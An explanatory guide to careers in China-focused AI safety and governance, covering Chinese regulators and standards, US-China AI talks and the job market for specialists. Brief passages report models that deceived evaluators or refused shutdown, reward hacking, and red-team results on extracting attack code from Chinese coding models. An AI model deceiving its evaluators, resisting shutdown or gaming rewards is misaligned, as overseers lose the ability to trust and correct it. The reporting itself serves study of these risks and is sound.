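# Careers in AI safety and governance that focus on China

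## What is China-focused AI safety and governance work?

China-focused AI safety and governance work is paid work on how companies and laboratories in China build AI, what they do to prevent harm, and how the Chinese state regulates it. People do this work both inside and outside China. For example, an engineer in Beijing may prepare a chatbot for a regulator's tests, while an analyst in Washington may explain that regulator's rules to officials who don't read Chinese.

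Researchers outside China mostly use "AI safety" to mean preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from misuse, such as using a system to break into a power grid or design a pathogen, or from loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. AI governance means the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build and use AI, and on what conditions. Both fields concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they often overlap. For example, a government that tests a model before its release needs engineers to run the test and lawyers to work out the legal consequences of a bad result.

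Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A decision in Hangzhou or Beijing can therefore affect users who have never dealt with a Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly expected Chinese technical standards to have effects across the world because so much AI development happens in China.

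### Anquan, one word for safety and security

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* (安全), a word the English version translates as "safety and security". An industry alliance expanded the pledge in July 2025, and the new official English title reversed the order to "Security and Safety", as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows. *Anquan* covers protection against both accidents and enemies, and readers can tell only from context which one an author means.

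The ambiguity has contributed to a dispute. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the 2024 pledge as a sign that leading developers in both countries agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objected in 2025. He pointed to a standard released that March by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI services. The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write sample test questions that treat the democratisation of Taiwan as a topic of this kind. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard, and Colville concluded that they probably also understood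 the pledge as putting political security first.

His evidence is good on what the regulator prioritizes. It is weaker on what developers do about catastrophic risk, since a company can screen its chatbot's remarks on Taiwan and also test whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The choice of translation matters to anyone who works with these texts. Always writing "safety" makes Chinese policy look closer to the concerns of Western AI laboratories than it is, while always writing "security" makes it look further from them than it is.

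### The main developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and publishes the weights of its models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has the Qwen team, which releases open-weight models in many sizes. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and builds the GLM series. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent, the company behind WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.

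It is hard to see from outside what these companies do about safety. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, tracks some of this work. Its September and October 2026 issues covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, found it encouraging that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had both begun to discuss artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation in public. Such statements are weak evidence of practice compared with ByteDance's new department, which is also a possible employer.

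The supply of chips limits all of these developers. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but that none had shipped yet. Six months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw few Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

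### How a policy reaches a company

Several Party and government bodies share responsibility for Chinese AI policy. The Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, as Xi Jinping did in 2023 with his Global AI Governance Initiative. The industry ministry, the science ministry and the national planning commission help carry it out, and the Foreign Ministry handles international talks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes binding rules for AI services available to the public. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and also drafts frameworks and standards for AI.

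The industry ministry's think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a fair example of how closely these institutions work together. CAICT runs the secretariat of the alliance behind the 2024 pledge. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented the expanded version in Shanghai with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that includes CAICT and represents China in AI safety exchanges abroad, hosted the session.

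A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must first file the model with the CAC and show that it meets the administration's standards. Under the March 2025 standard, which took effect that November, the company must filter its training data and label data by set methods. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that together cover every language and type of content the service offers, and update the questions at least once a month. According to the China Media Project, the standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so companies had about 21 months to get ready, and several of them had helped write it.

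Statutes play a smaller part. China's legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but these created no new duties for developers. AI Safety in China saw them as part of a wider strategy of amending existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. TC260 released the second version of its safety framework the same year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had been slow to issue further binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Binding measures have continued, however, and by October 2026 China had new export controls on AI.

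The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is the latest product of that yearly routine. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative, which explicitly links it to the party's priorities. The CAC guided the work, and TC260 organised the drafting with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies. Like the two earlier versions, the framework sorts risks into classes, matches technical measures to them and adds governance measures.

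The notice gives only this outline. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, provides more detail and puts the number of drafting bodies at 26. According to the commentary, the largest change is that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots now have their own entries among the risks. Under an appendix on agents, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When an agent goes out of service, the operator revokes its credentials and stops any processes still running.

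The same commentary notes that the document includes cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. The document also treats threats to state ideology as AI risks, and clause 2.1.4(c) adds supply-chain cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls. It therefore covers the full range of meanings of *anquan*, and an American negotiator who expects only technical dangers will find US chip policy listed among the risks.

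None of this binds companies yet. The Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations, and there is some evidence for this. When version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, TC260 was already inviting experts to help develop a national standard for grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. OhmyNews describes requirements passing from a national standard to rules for each industry, and then to the grading that companies do themselves. The framework does not always come before the standard. China had issued a national standard on agent identity before Framework 3.0 built a whole life cycle around it.

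Official priorities in China also shift, sometimes quickly. A report from a large state-affiliated think tank, summarised in the 24th issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, accepted that loss of control was a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk. The day after Framework 3.0 was released, and days before Xi was due in Washington, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the framework in reply to questions about warnings from American AI researchers. He also called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

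### The official talks between the United States and China

Diplomats call talks between officials track 1. Unofficial dialogues are called track 2 if they include only outside experts, and track 1.5 if they also include officials. Only track 1 talks can commit a government, and there have been few on AI.

The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the CAC and three other agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American chip controls. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a common project. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*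 counts the round as a failure and notes that diplomats rather than technical experts headed the Chinese delegation.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary included this. It is doubtful that the earlier Geneva talks led to the agreement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats it as a result of those talks, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time that the talks were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. After the Lima summit, formal discussion of AI risks stopped until 2026.

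Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one by then, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that it was hard for competitors to agree on guardrails. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed AI among the important issues that got only "a light touch" at the summit.

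Chinese experts were more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and instead proposed narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, rehearsals for an AI emergency, and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocity and warned that China would not accept a compliance system defined by the United States alone.

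At the Washington summit in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the matching Chinese announcement. The texts differ on the name of the technology, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

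This is the most concrete item in the record since Lima, but much of it is still undefined. An investor AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end of the line. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xiao had proposed something similar in May, but Bessent was stating an American expectation, not agreed text.

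Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI always stays under human control, but does not mention the military. So far, only the US government has reported the military understanding, which is weaker than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons that both governments put in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained which actions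 count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

Press coverage up to late November describes the leaders' meeting but no separate session of the dialogue. The presidents may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that much of the difficulty lies with the agencies below the presidents. It says an endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

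### The kinds of work

China-focused AI safety and governance work includes translating policy frameworks, briefing delegations, testing models and filing them with regulators. The table below sorts this work by employer and output, though some organisations belong in several rows. Concordia AI, for example, publishes analysis in English, monitors the risks of frontier models and hosts a safety forum in Shanghai. Funders also hire a few people. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* carried a notice from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was looking for grantmakers with a China background. A shortage of China specialists does not necessarily mean that there are many paid posts.

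| Kind of work | Typical employer | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Think tanks, university centres, newsletters, news organisations | Translations, policy briefs, reports on Chinese rules and companies |
| Government | Foreign, trade and security ministries; state testing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Briefings for negotiators, export-control decisions, model evaluations |
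| Dialogue | Non-profit organisations and universities that bring experts together | Meetings, background papers, joint statements |
| Work inside China | AI developers, CAICT, research laboratories, universities, Concordia AI | Draft standards, safety tests, filings with the CAC |
| Technical and company work outside China | AI developers, independent testing groups, firms that use Chinese models | Tests of open-weight models, security reviews, compliance advice |

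## How much is expertise on Chinese AI worth, and to whom?

Complaints about a shortage of China expertise often treat three questions as one: whether governments and companies would make better decisions about AI if they knew more about China, whether employers will pay for that knowledge, and whether one more person adds anything, given who else would take the job. The answers can differ, since a ministry may badly need someone who can read Chinese AI rules but have no budget to hire anyone, while a think tank may pay for a post that fifty other applicants could fill just as well.

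A rough formula keeps the questions apart:

value of a person's work = stakes of the decision × change in the chance of a better choice × chance of being heard × share not replaceable

The stakes are the difference in value between a good choice and a bad one. The last factor is what remains after subtracting what the next candidate would have achieved in the same post. Salary is not in the formula because employers pay from their own budgets for their own purposes. Salary still matters indirectly, since people without a post rarely have a chance to influence decisions.

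Suppose a trade ministry must respond to a new Chinese rule on open-weight models, and the right response is worth $1 billion more than the wrong one (all numbers here are invented). Good analysis would raise the ministry's chance of choosing well from 60% to 65%. The analyst has a 10% chance of reaching the decision-makers, and the runner-up for the job would have achieved 80% as much. The analyst's contribution is then $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or $1 million. In an office with a 50% chance of reaching the decision-makers, the same analyst would contribute $5 million. In the original office, if the runner-up were 98% as good, the analyst would contribute only $100,000.

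Nobody knows the real numbers, but the factors multiply, so excellent analysis that no one reads is worth nothing. The second factor can also be negative. *Policy*, Jordan Schneider's career guide for readers of his newsletter, includes a warning from the China analyst David Fishman that knowing a little can be worse than knowing nothing, because early praise leads people to overrate what they know.

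### Decisions that better knowledge might have changed

DeepSeek is the best-known surprise in Chinese AI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, after investors noticed that a Chinese company had come close to the American leaders at an apparently tiny cost. People who followed Chinese AI already knew much of this. DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024, and a long interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was available in English that November. In December DeepSeek published the figure that later made headlines, about $5.6 million, in a technical report on its V3 model. It said there that the sum covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. A careful reader would have been less surprised by the model and more sceptical of the cost figure. But this was a mistake by investors, so it is weaker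 evidence about how governments decide.

Claims that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, bear more directly on policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Specialists could have pointed both to the "AI Plus" initiative that the Chinese government had announced that March, which mostly concerned using AI in industry, and to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had openly named AGI as his company's goal. "China is racing to AGI" was thus a fair description of some companies and a doubtful, though not clearly wrong, description of the state. The evidence on the state's intentions is mixed. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for instance, cites a line in China's 2017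 AI plan about the need to "firmly seize the strategic initiative".

The clearest claims that ignorance of China has done harm come from outside AI. The Diplomat's *Europe's Dangerous Gap in China Expertise* (2025) reports that Italy hardly consulted experts before joining the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, in 2019. The promised investments never came, and by 2023 Rome was preparing to leave. The article suggests that systematic consultation might have prevented this, which is plausible but impossible to check. Its other example, Germany's slowness to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks, fits the argument less well. The analyst Tim Rühlig blames the delay on internal divisions and economic ties to China, and better advice would not have helped if ministers already understood the risk but wanted the trade.

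The same article describes a case in which advice apparently worked. In 2018 Myanmar faced a $7.3 billion bill for a Chinese-backed port. With discreet help from Western experts, its government negotiated the project down to $1.3 billion. In the formula's terms, the stakes were about $6 billion and the advisers had direct access to the negotiators, a position few analysts of Chinese AI are in.

### The supply of specialists

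The fullest evidence on the supply of China expertise comes from the US-China Education Trust's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026). The trust, a Washington non-profit that promotes exchanges between the two countries, set up a working group of eight led by David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Between September 2025 and January 2026 the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, and most of its members travelled to Beijing in December to meet scholars, officials and businesses. The US Embassy in Beijing funded the work.

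The working group estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them on short undergraduate programmes, down from 11,000 in 2019. Its data come from Open Doors, a survey of students who earn academic credit, which counted 1,749 in 2023/24. The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) gives the peak as nearly 15,000 in 2011/12. Beatrice Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that Ambassador Nicholas Burns's staff contacted Chinese universities before he left Beijing in January 2025 and found 1,104 American students. If the trend continues, the working group expects a "critical shortage" of expertise on China within a decade, as today's specialists retire.

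The causes lie on both sides. China refuses visas to some scholars because of what they study, censors more than it used to, and has stopped a small number of foreigners from leaving the country. The US government has suspended or closed the programmes that used to pay for study in China. Fulbright, the Boren Awards and the Critical Language Scholarship were still suspended as of September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts*. In late 2025, the government also halted Title VI funding, which supports language and area studies at American universities, Kevin Chen reports in *China opens door to 100,000 American students*. Universities apply security rules written for engineering to historians as well, and some states bar their public universities from most contact with China. Many students also fear that time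 in China will keep them from holding a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. In a talk for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the political scientist Rory Truex gives another reason, which is that Americans have fewer economic opportunities in China than they used to.

The working group makes eight recommendations, none of which would create a job for people who come back from China. It wants the US government to endorse study in China publicly, restore the suspended funding and add a new fellowship, and explain which kinds of contact cause problems for a security clearance. It wants universities to prepare travellers better and apply lighter security rules to the humanities than to engineering. The group also asks for support for American campuses in China, regular talks between the two governments about education, and pressure on Chinese institutions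 to admit researchers.

These figures are an imperfect measure of expertise on Chinese AI, because the group studied the social sciences and humanities and counted students rather than experts or vacancies. The 1,749 also excludes Americans who grew up speaking Chinese, researchers born in China and people who learned Mandarin in Taiwan. The trust has a stake in the subject too, since it exists to promote exchanges. But a fall of more than 80% in six years is too large for these limits to explain. In September 2026, Xi Jinping invited 100,000 young Americans to China for study and exchanges over five years, as The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?* describes, but this may not reverse the fall. The trust had already looked at the visits to China that began in 2023, mostly tours of one to three weeks, and expected them to have no direct effect on the supply of experts in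 the short or medium term.

British supply has been flat for much longer. The number of Chinese Studies students had not grown in 25 years, according to HEPI's *No growth in Chinese Studies graduates during China’s ascendancy* (2022), and the number of departments offering Chinese Studies as a single-subject degree fell from 13 to nine between 2019 and 2020. The government has been training its own staff instead, which the British Academy's *UK China Audit Evidence Submission* (2025) also favours. David Lammy told Parliament that the Foreign Office had given over 1,000 civil servants some training on China in a year, according to a summary of his letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Foreign Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2025). Only a little over 50 had reached C1, an advanced level of Mandarin, in five years.

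According to The Diplomat, the European Union has the talent and plenty of good research, at institutes such as MERICS in Berlin and IFRI in Paris, but lacks a route from researchers to ministers. MERICS lists several remedies that governments have tried, including a Dutch coordinator for China and economic security, a French scheme that seconds officials to MERICS itself, and a national China centre that Sweden set up in 2021. The SOAS China Institute's *Europe's Fragmented China Expertise* (2025) credits Germany's SWP, a permanent policy research institute, with depth and continuity but warns that it may react slowly. The looser British system reacts faster but retains less knowledge.

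### The demand for them

People who work in the field describe a different market. Schneider writes in his guide that "supply exceeds demand" for policy analysis, and that even people with proven expertise in subjects as popular as Chinese technology struggle to find work. He suggests that anyone who could be happy in another career should probably choose it. His view deserves some weight because he has reasons to be more encouraging. He believes China analysts have an important part to play this century, and 80,000 Hours sponsored the guide.

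The guide is also the source of a much-repeated estimate by Schneider that there seem to be "maybe only thirty analysts" working on China and technology at think tanks and research firms. The sentence first appeared in the original 2022 version, *China Policy*, and Schneider kept it word for word when he revised the guide in July 2025, so by late 2026 the estimate was at least four years old. It is the impression of someone who knows the field, mostly in Washington, and he describes no method of counting. It leaves out governments, universities and AI companies, and it covers all of Chinese technology, not just AI safety. One ChinaTalk reader commented that the number matched their own impression. Another, who had just found a first full-time job as a China policy analyst in Beijing, wrote that the supply of talent "far exceeds" the demand.

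There appears to be no public count of current vacancies for work on Chinese AI, so the size of the surplus is unknown. Applications for junior posts give some idea. The political scientist Paul Staniland (2026) tells students in *Entering the foreign policy community in 2026* that well-known think tanks get hundreds of applicants for research internships in every cycle. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time staff its recommended research groups can employ to work on China. It expects few full-time posts for specialist translators, and thinks the leading American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China.

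Employers who ask for China knowledge really want some other skill with China knowledge on top, according to a journalist who spent 20 years in China and commented on Schneider's guide. Gerard DiPippo, a former CIA analyst, has a similar impression that the agency wants economists, technologists and programmers more than regional specialists, partly because officers can learn about a region on the job. An engineer who can test a Chinese model and read its documentation, or a lawyer who can compare filing rules, is therefore harder to replace than a China generalist.

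Governments sometimes cut China posts while calling China their main concern. In July 2025 the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people, including its top experts on the South China Sea, according to NPR's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025). The department replied that other offices would take over the essential work. A year later the US Air Force decided to remove all ten civilian posts at its China Aerospace Studies Institute from 1 October 2026. Military Times' *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026) quotes the director, Brendan Mulvaney, as saying that the civilians had always done all the research. The Air Force says military staff will continue the mission.

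Readers valued the institute's work enough to download more than 50,000 of its reports in 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* Mulvaney says the cut had nothing to do with the institute's mission. The Air Force had to shed civilian jobs, and the institute did not teach officers, which is its parent university's purpose. The institute studied aircraft and missiles, but AI analysts whose jobs depend on a larger organisation's budget run the same risk.

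Some people report unmet demand. Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust, told The PIE News that the US government cannot hire enough Americans with first-hand China experience. A speaker in Horizon Launchpad's *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute*, a piece on careers in public policy, sees "so much need" for people who think about technology and China. Neither says how many posts there are. Levine and Schneider could both be right, because an agency can be short of people who have lived in China and can get a security clearance while a think tank turns away graduates who have good Chinese but no other specialism.

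A shortage of jobs can also reduce the number of future experts. Meredith Chen (2026), in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, blames the shrinking number of American specialists on a lack of career paths, along with geopolitics. The British Chamber of Commerce Shanghai's *Building UK China Capability Through Education* found few structured careers for British graduates with Chinese language skills. Of the students it cites, 60% would be more likely to study Mandarin if they knew they could get an internship. The British government plans a China Pathway for new civil servants, with China-focused jobs and language training, but it will take only "a small number of new entrants" from 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mandarin Language* (2025).

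### How 80,000 Hours counts the people already at work

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* is the best-known case for this career. It argues, among other things, that each newcomer should matter more because few people do the work. The charity guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide and that fewer than 10% of them try to improve coordination between China and the West, which gives "less than 100 people".

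The 10% estimate rests on a footnote in which 80,000 Hours counted staff at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, in October 2021 and found three people out of 60 working on China. That is 5%, which would give about 50 people worldwide instead of 100. The 60 were not a random sample, since both organisations are Western, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. 80,000 Hours has since updated the page with Chinese institutions and policies from 2025 and 2026, but the headcount is still from 2021. Its figure can't be added to Schneider's thirty or checked against it, because Schneider counts technology analysts of every outlook, while 80,000 Hours counts people who work for coordination.

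The larger weakness is the inference that a newcomer will have a large effect because few people work in the field. A newcomer can do a lot if the field is small because others have overlooked it, but if few organisations will pay for the work, a newcomer mostly competes for an existing post. 80,000 Hours makes its claim only if other things are equal, and the evidence on demand suggests that they often are not. The argument is strongest for people who can bring in new money or start something that would not otherwise exist, such as a newsletter or a research partnership between laboratories.

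### Reasons for and against the career

80,000 Hours also argues that countries and companies will tend to do too little to make advanced AI safe, because everyone benefits from safety but only those who slow down to achieve it lose ground. They may even skip precautions to be first. The charity does not expect China and the United States to solve this without deliberate effort, because a rising power and an established one often distrust each other and the two governments differ in ideology. It sees some room for progress in China's growing interest in AI safety, including new research at universities and official recognition of loss of control as a risk. It adds that knowledge of China remains useful in other work if a career in this field does not work out.

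According to the same 80,000 Hours page, a person on this path will have a large effect only if four conditions hold. They must be in the right place when an important decision comes up, and they must have the judgement to push it the right way. AI must matter as much as people fear or hope, and the coordination problem must be solvable but not resolve on its own. 80,000 Hours doubts that all four will hold together and concludes that the median person on this path will have little impact. It still recommends the path because the effect could be very large in the rare cases where they do. As an illustration, if the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all four would hold one time in sixteen. Whether the path is a good bet depends on how large the rare success would be, which no one has measured, and on how a person feels about a career that will probably change little.

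The work can also do harm. Someone who contacts officials or laboratories without consulting others can damage relationships that took years to build. A useful compromise on AI may help one side misuse the technology. The charity advises people to build a good network and avoid acting alone, which is sensible, though it favours people who already have connections.

A more basic doubt is that understanding may not matter much, because governments pursue power and money and hire experts to justify or carry out what they have already decided. The cuts at the State Department and Germany's delay over Huawei fit this view. Kelsey Broderick, another contributor to Schneider's guide, comes close to it when she writes that a government analyst's findings are used to support the administration's overall China policy, which she describes as competitive and antagonistic. In a private company, the same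 knowledge is used to protect business with China.

Schneider replies that politicians and their staff do not act at random, so the ideas that reach them must have some influence. He believes that his newsletter's work on export controls helped produce smarter policy, though he is not a neutral judge of that. The Diplomat has better-documented examples. Germany's 2023 China strategy credits outside experts and drew on research from MERICS and SWP. In the United States, Adrian Zenz's research on human rights abuses in Xinjiang contributed to sanctions and a law against imports made with forced labour.

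These examples count against the strongest version of the doubt but support a weaker one. US officials listened to Zenz when Washington was already turning against Beijing, and his evidence made a tougher policy more precise. Specialists seem to have most influence over how a government pursues an aim it already holds, for example in deciding which goods to ban or what to test before a model's release. The September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents may create such work, since officials who want the channel to function will need people who know which Chinese agency should answer.

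## What do analysts of Chinese AI do at research institutes and in the press?

Analysts of Chinese AI spend most of their time reading. They go through Chinese laws, technical standards, company papers and speeches, decide which matter, and explain them to people who can't read the originals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies advanced AI, calls this "China-watching". In its early 2026 vacancy for an *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, IAPS assesses applicants' China-watching separately from their "strategic thinking" about what governments should do. Analysts spend the rest of their time on interviews, data sets, conferences and briefings.

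### One Chinese report, from download to briefing

In November 2025 CAICT, the testing body under China's industry ministry, published a long report on AI safety. Two English-language newsletters, AI Safety in China and ChinAI, covered it in detail. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, where he translates Chinese writing on AI. His readers vote on what he translates next, and in 2026 they chose CAICT's invitation to companies to join a new round of safety tests. The invitation had few details, so Ding went back to the November report for the earlier results in his ChinAI post *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

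Analysts also need to check the file itself. Ding describes a 40-page PDF, while AI Safety in China gives the length as 58 pages, so an analyst who cites a page number should say which copy it comes from. Saving a copy also helps, because web pages disappear. Ding uses the Internet Archive every week.

CAICT had tested 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts got working attack code out of the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused more advanced prompt attacks less than 40% of the time. The same report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

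Given who wrote the report and what CAICT measured, it supports neither of two headlines that a hasty reader could take from it. "Beijing admits its AI models are dangerous" would please people who want tougher export controls, while someone who wants cooperation might prefer "China is preparing for loss of control".

CAICT helps to write national standards and organise company pledges, so the report is a good guide to what CAICT's own testers will work on. It is less reliable on what companies must do, because a different body, the CAC, decides whether a chatbot can launch. A set of CAICT slides on the same subject, which Ding translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, is not binding, although its four authors come from CAICT, CAICT's industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

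Other Chinese texts from the same weeks varied widely in rank. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered an arms control white paper from the State Council Information Office, which speaks for the central government. The white paper describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". An expert committee of the World Internet Conference went further and wrote of threats to human survival. The CAC organises that conference, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the newsletter concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the subject. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote an essay asking for a law that would let the central government suspend dangerous AI development. Summarising his essay as "China may halt dangerous AI" would be false, because it is one scholar's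 proposal, and Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

Translation comes next. Ding writes "safety/security" for *anquan* and often prints the Chinese for a difficult term beside his English so that readers can check it. This looks clumsy but prevents mistakes. For example, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved "sensitive categories", and CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. If a translator writes "safety risk" instead, an American reader will probably think of instructions for making bombs. Content security in China also covers banned political speech, which may account for some or all of the 6%.

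Analysts need to treat numbers with the same suspicion. According to CAICT, one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would mean very different things. CAICT doesn't name the model, or the models in most of its other results. The 15 coding models are all Chinese, so their ratings can't show whether they are riskier than American ones, and more than half come from a single company.

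Analysts compare a text with what the systems do when they can. Peking University researchers found that a short question about two paths in a tree made R1 reason endlessly, and since R1 is open-weight, anyone with enough computing power can try this. The cyber figures are harder to check, because working attack code does not guarantee a successful attack. A team that included the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested seven frontier models on more realistic networks. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. Both sets of results date from 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

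CAICT also makes mistakes. Its slides mention a game of Chinese chess between DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which Ding believes was ordinary chess. In the same slides, CAICT warns that criminals could install KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers, in under five minutes, but an outside analysis cited in ChinAI found the tool technically underwhelming.

Ding himself wrongly concluded in 2025 that CAICT's safety tests had shrunk. In April 2024 the tests had covered topics such as whether a model seeks power, but a year later they seemed to be mostly about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Ding had missed the tests of coding models, and he corrected himself in 2026. AI Safety in China had already described those tests, so he would have caught the error sooner by comparing notes with a second reader.

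The 2026 results will also be easy to misread. Companies register, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and then it issues certificates and publishes results. Developers that expect to do badly can presumably stay out, and good results would then be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. One test measures an "AI coding autonomy rate", which sounds like a measure of loss of control but could just as well be the share of a program that a coding tool writes without help.

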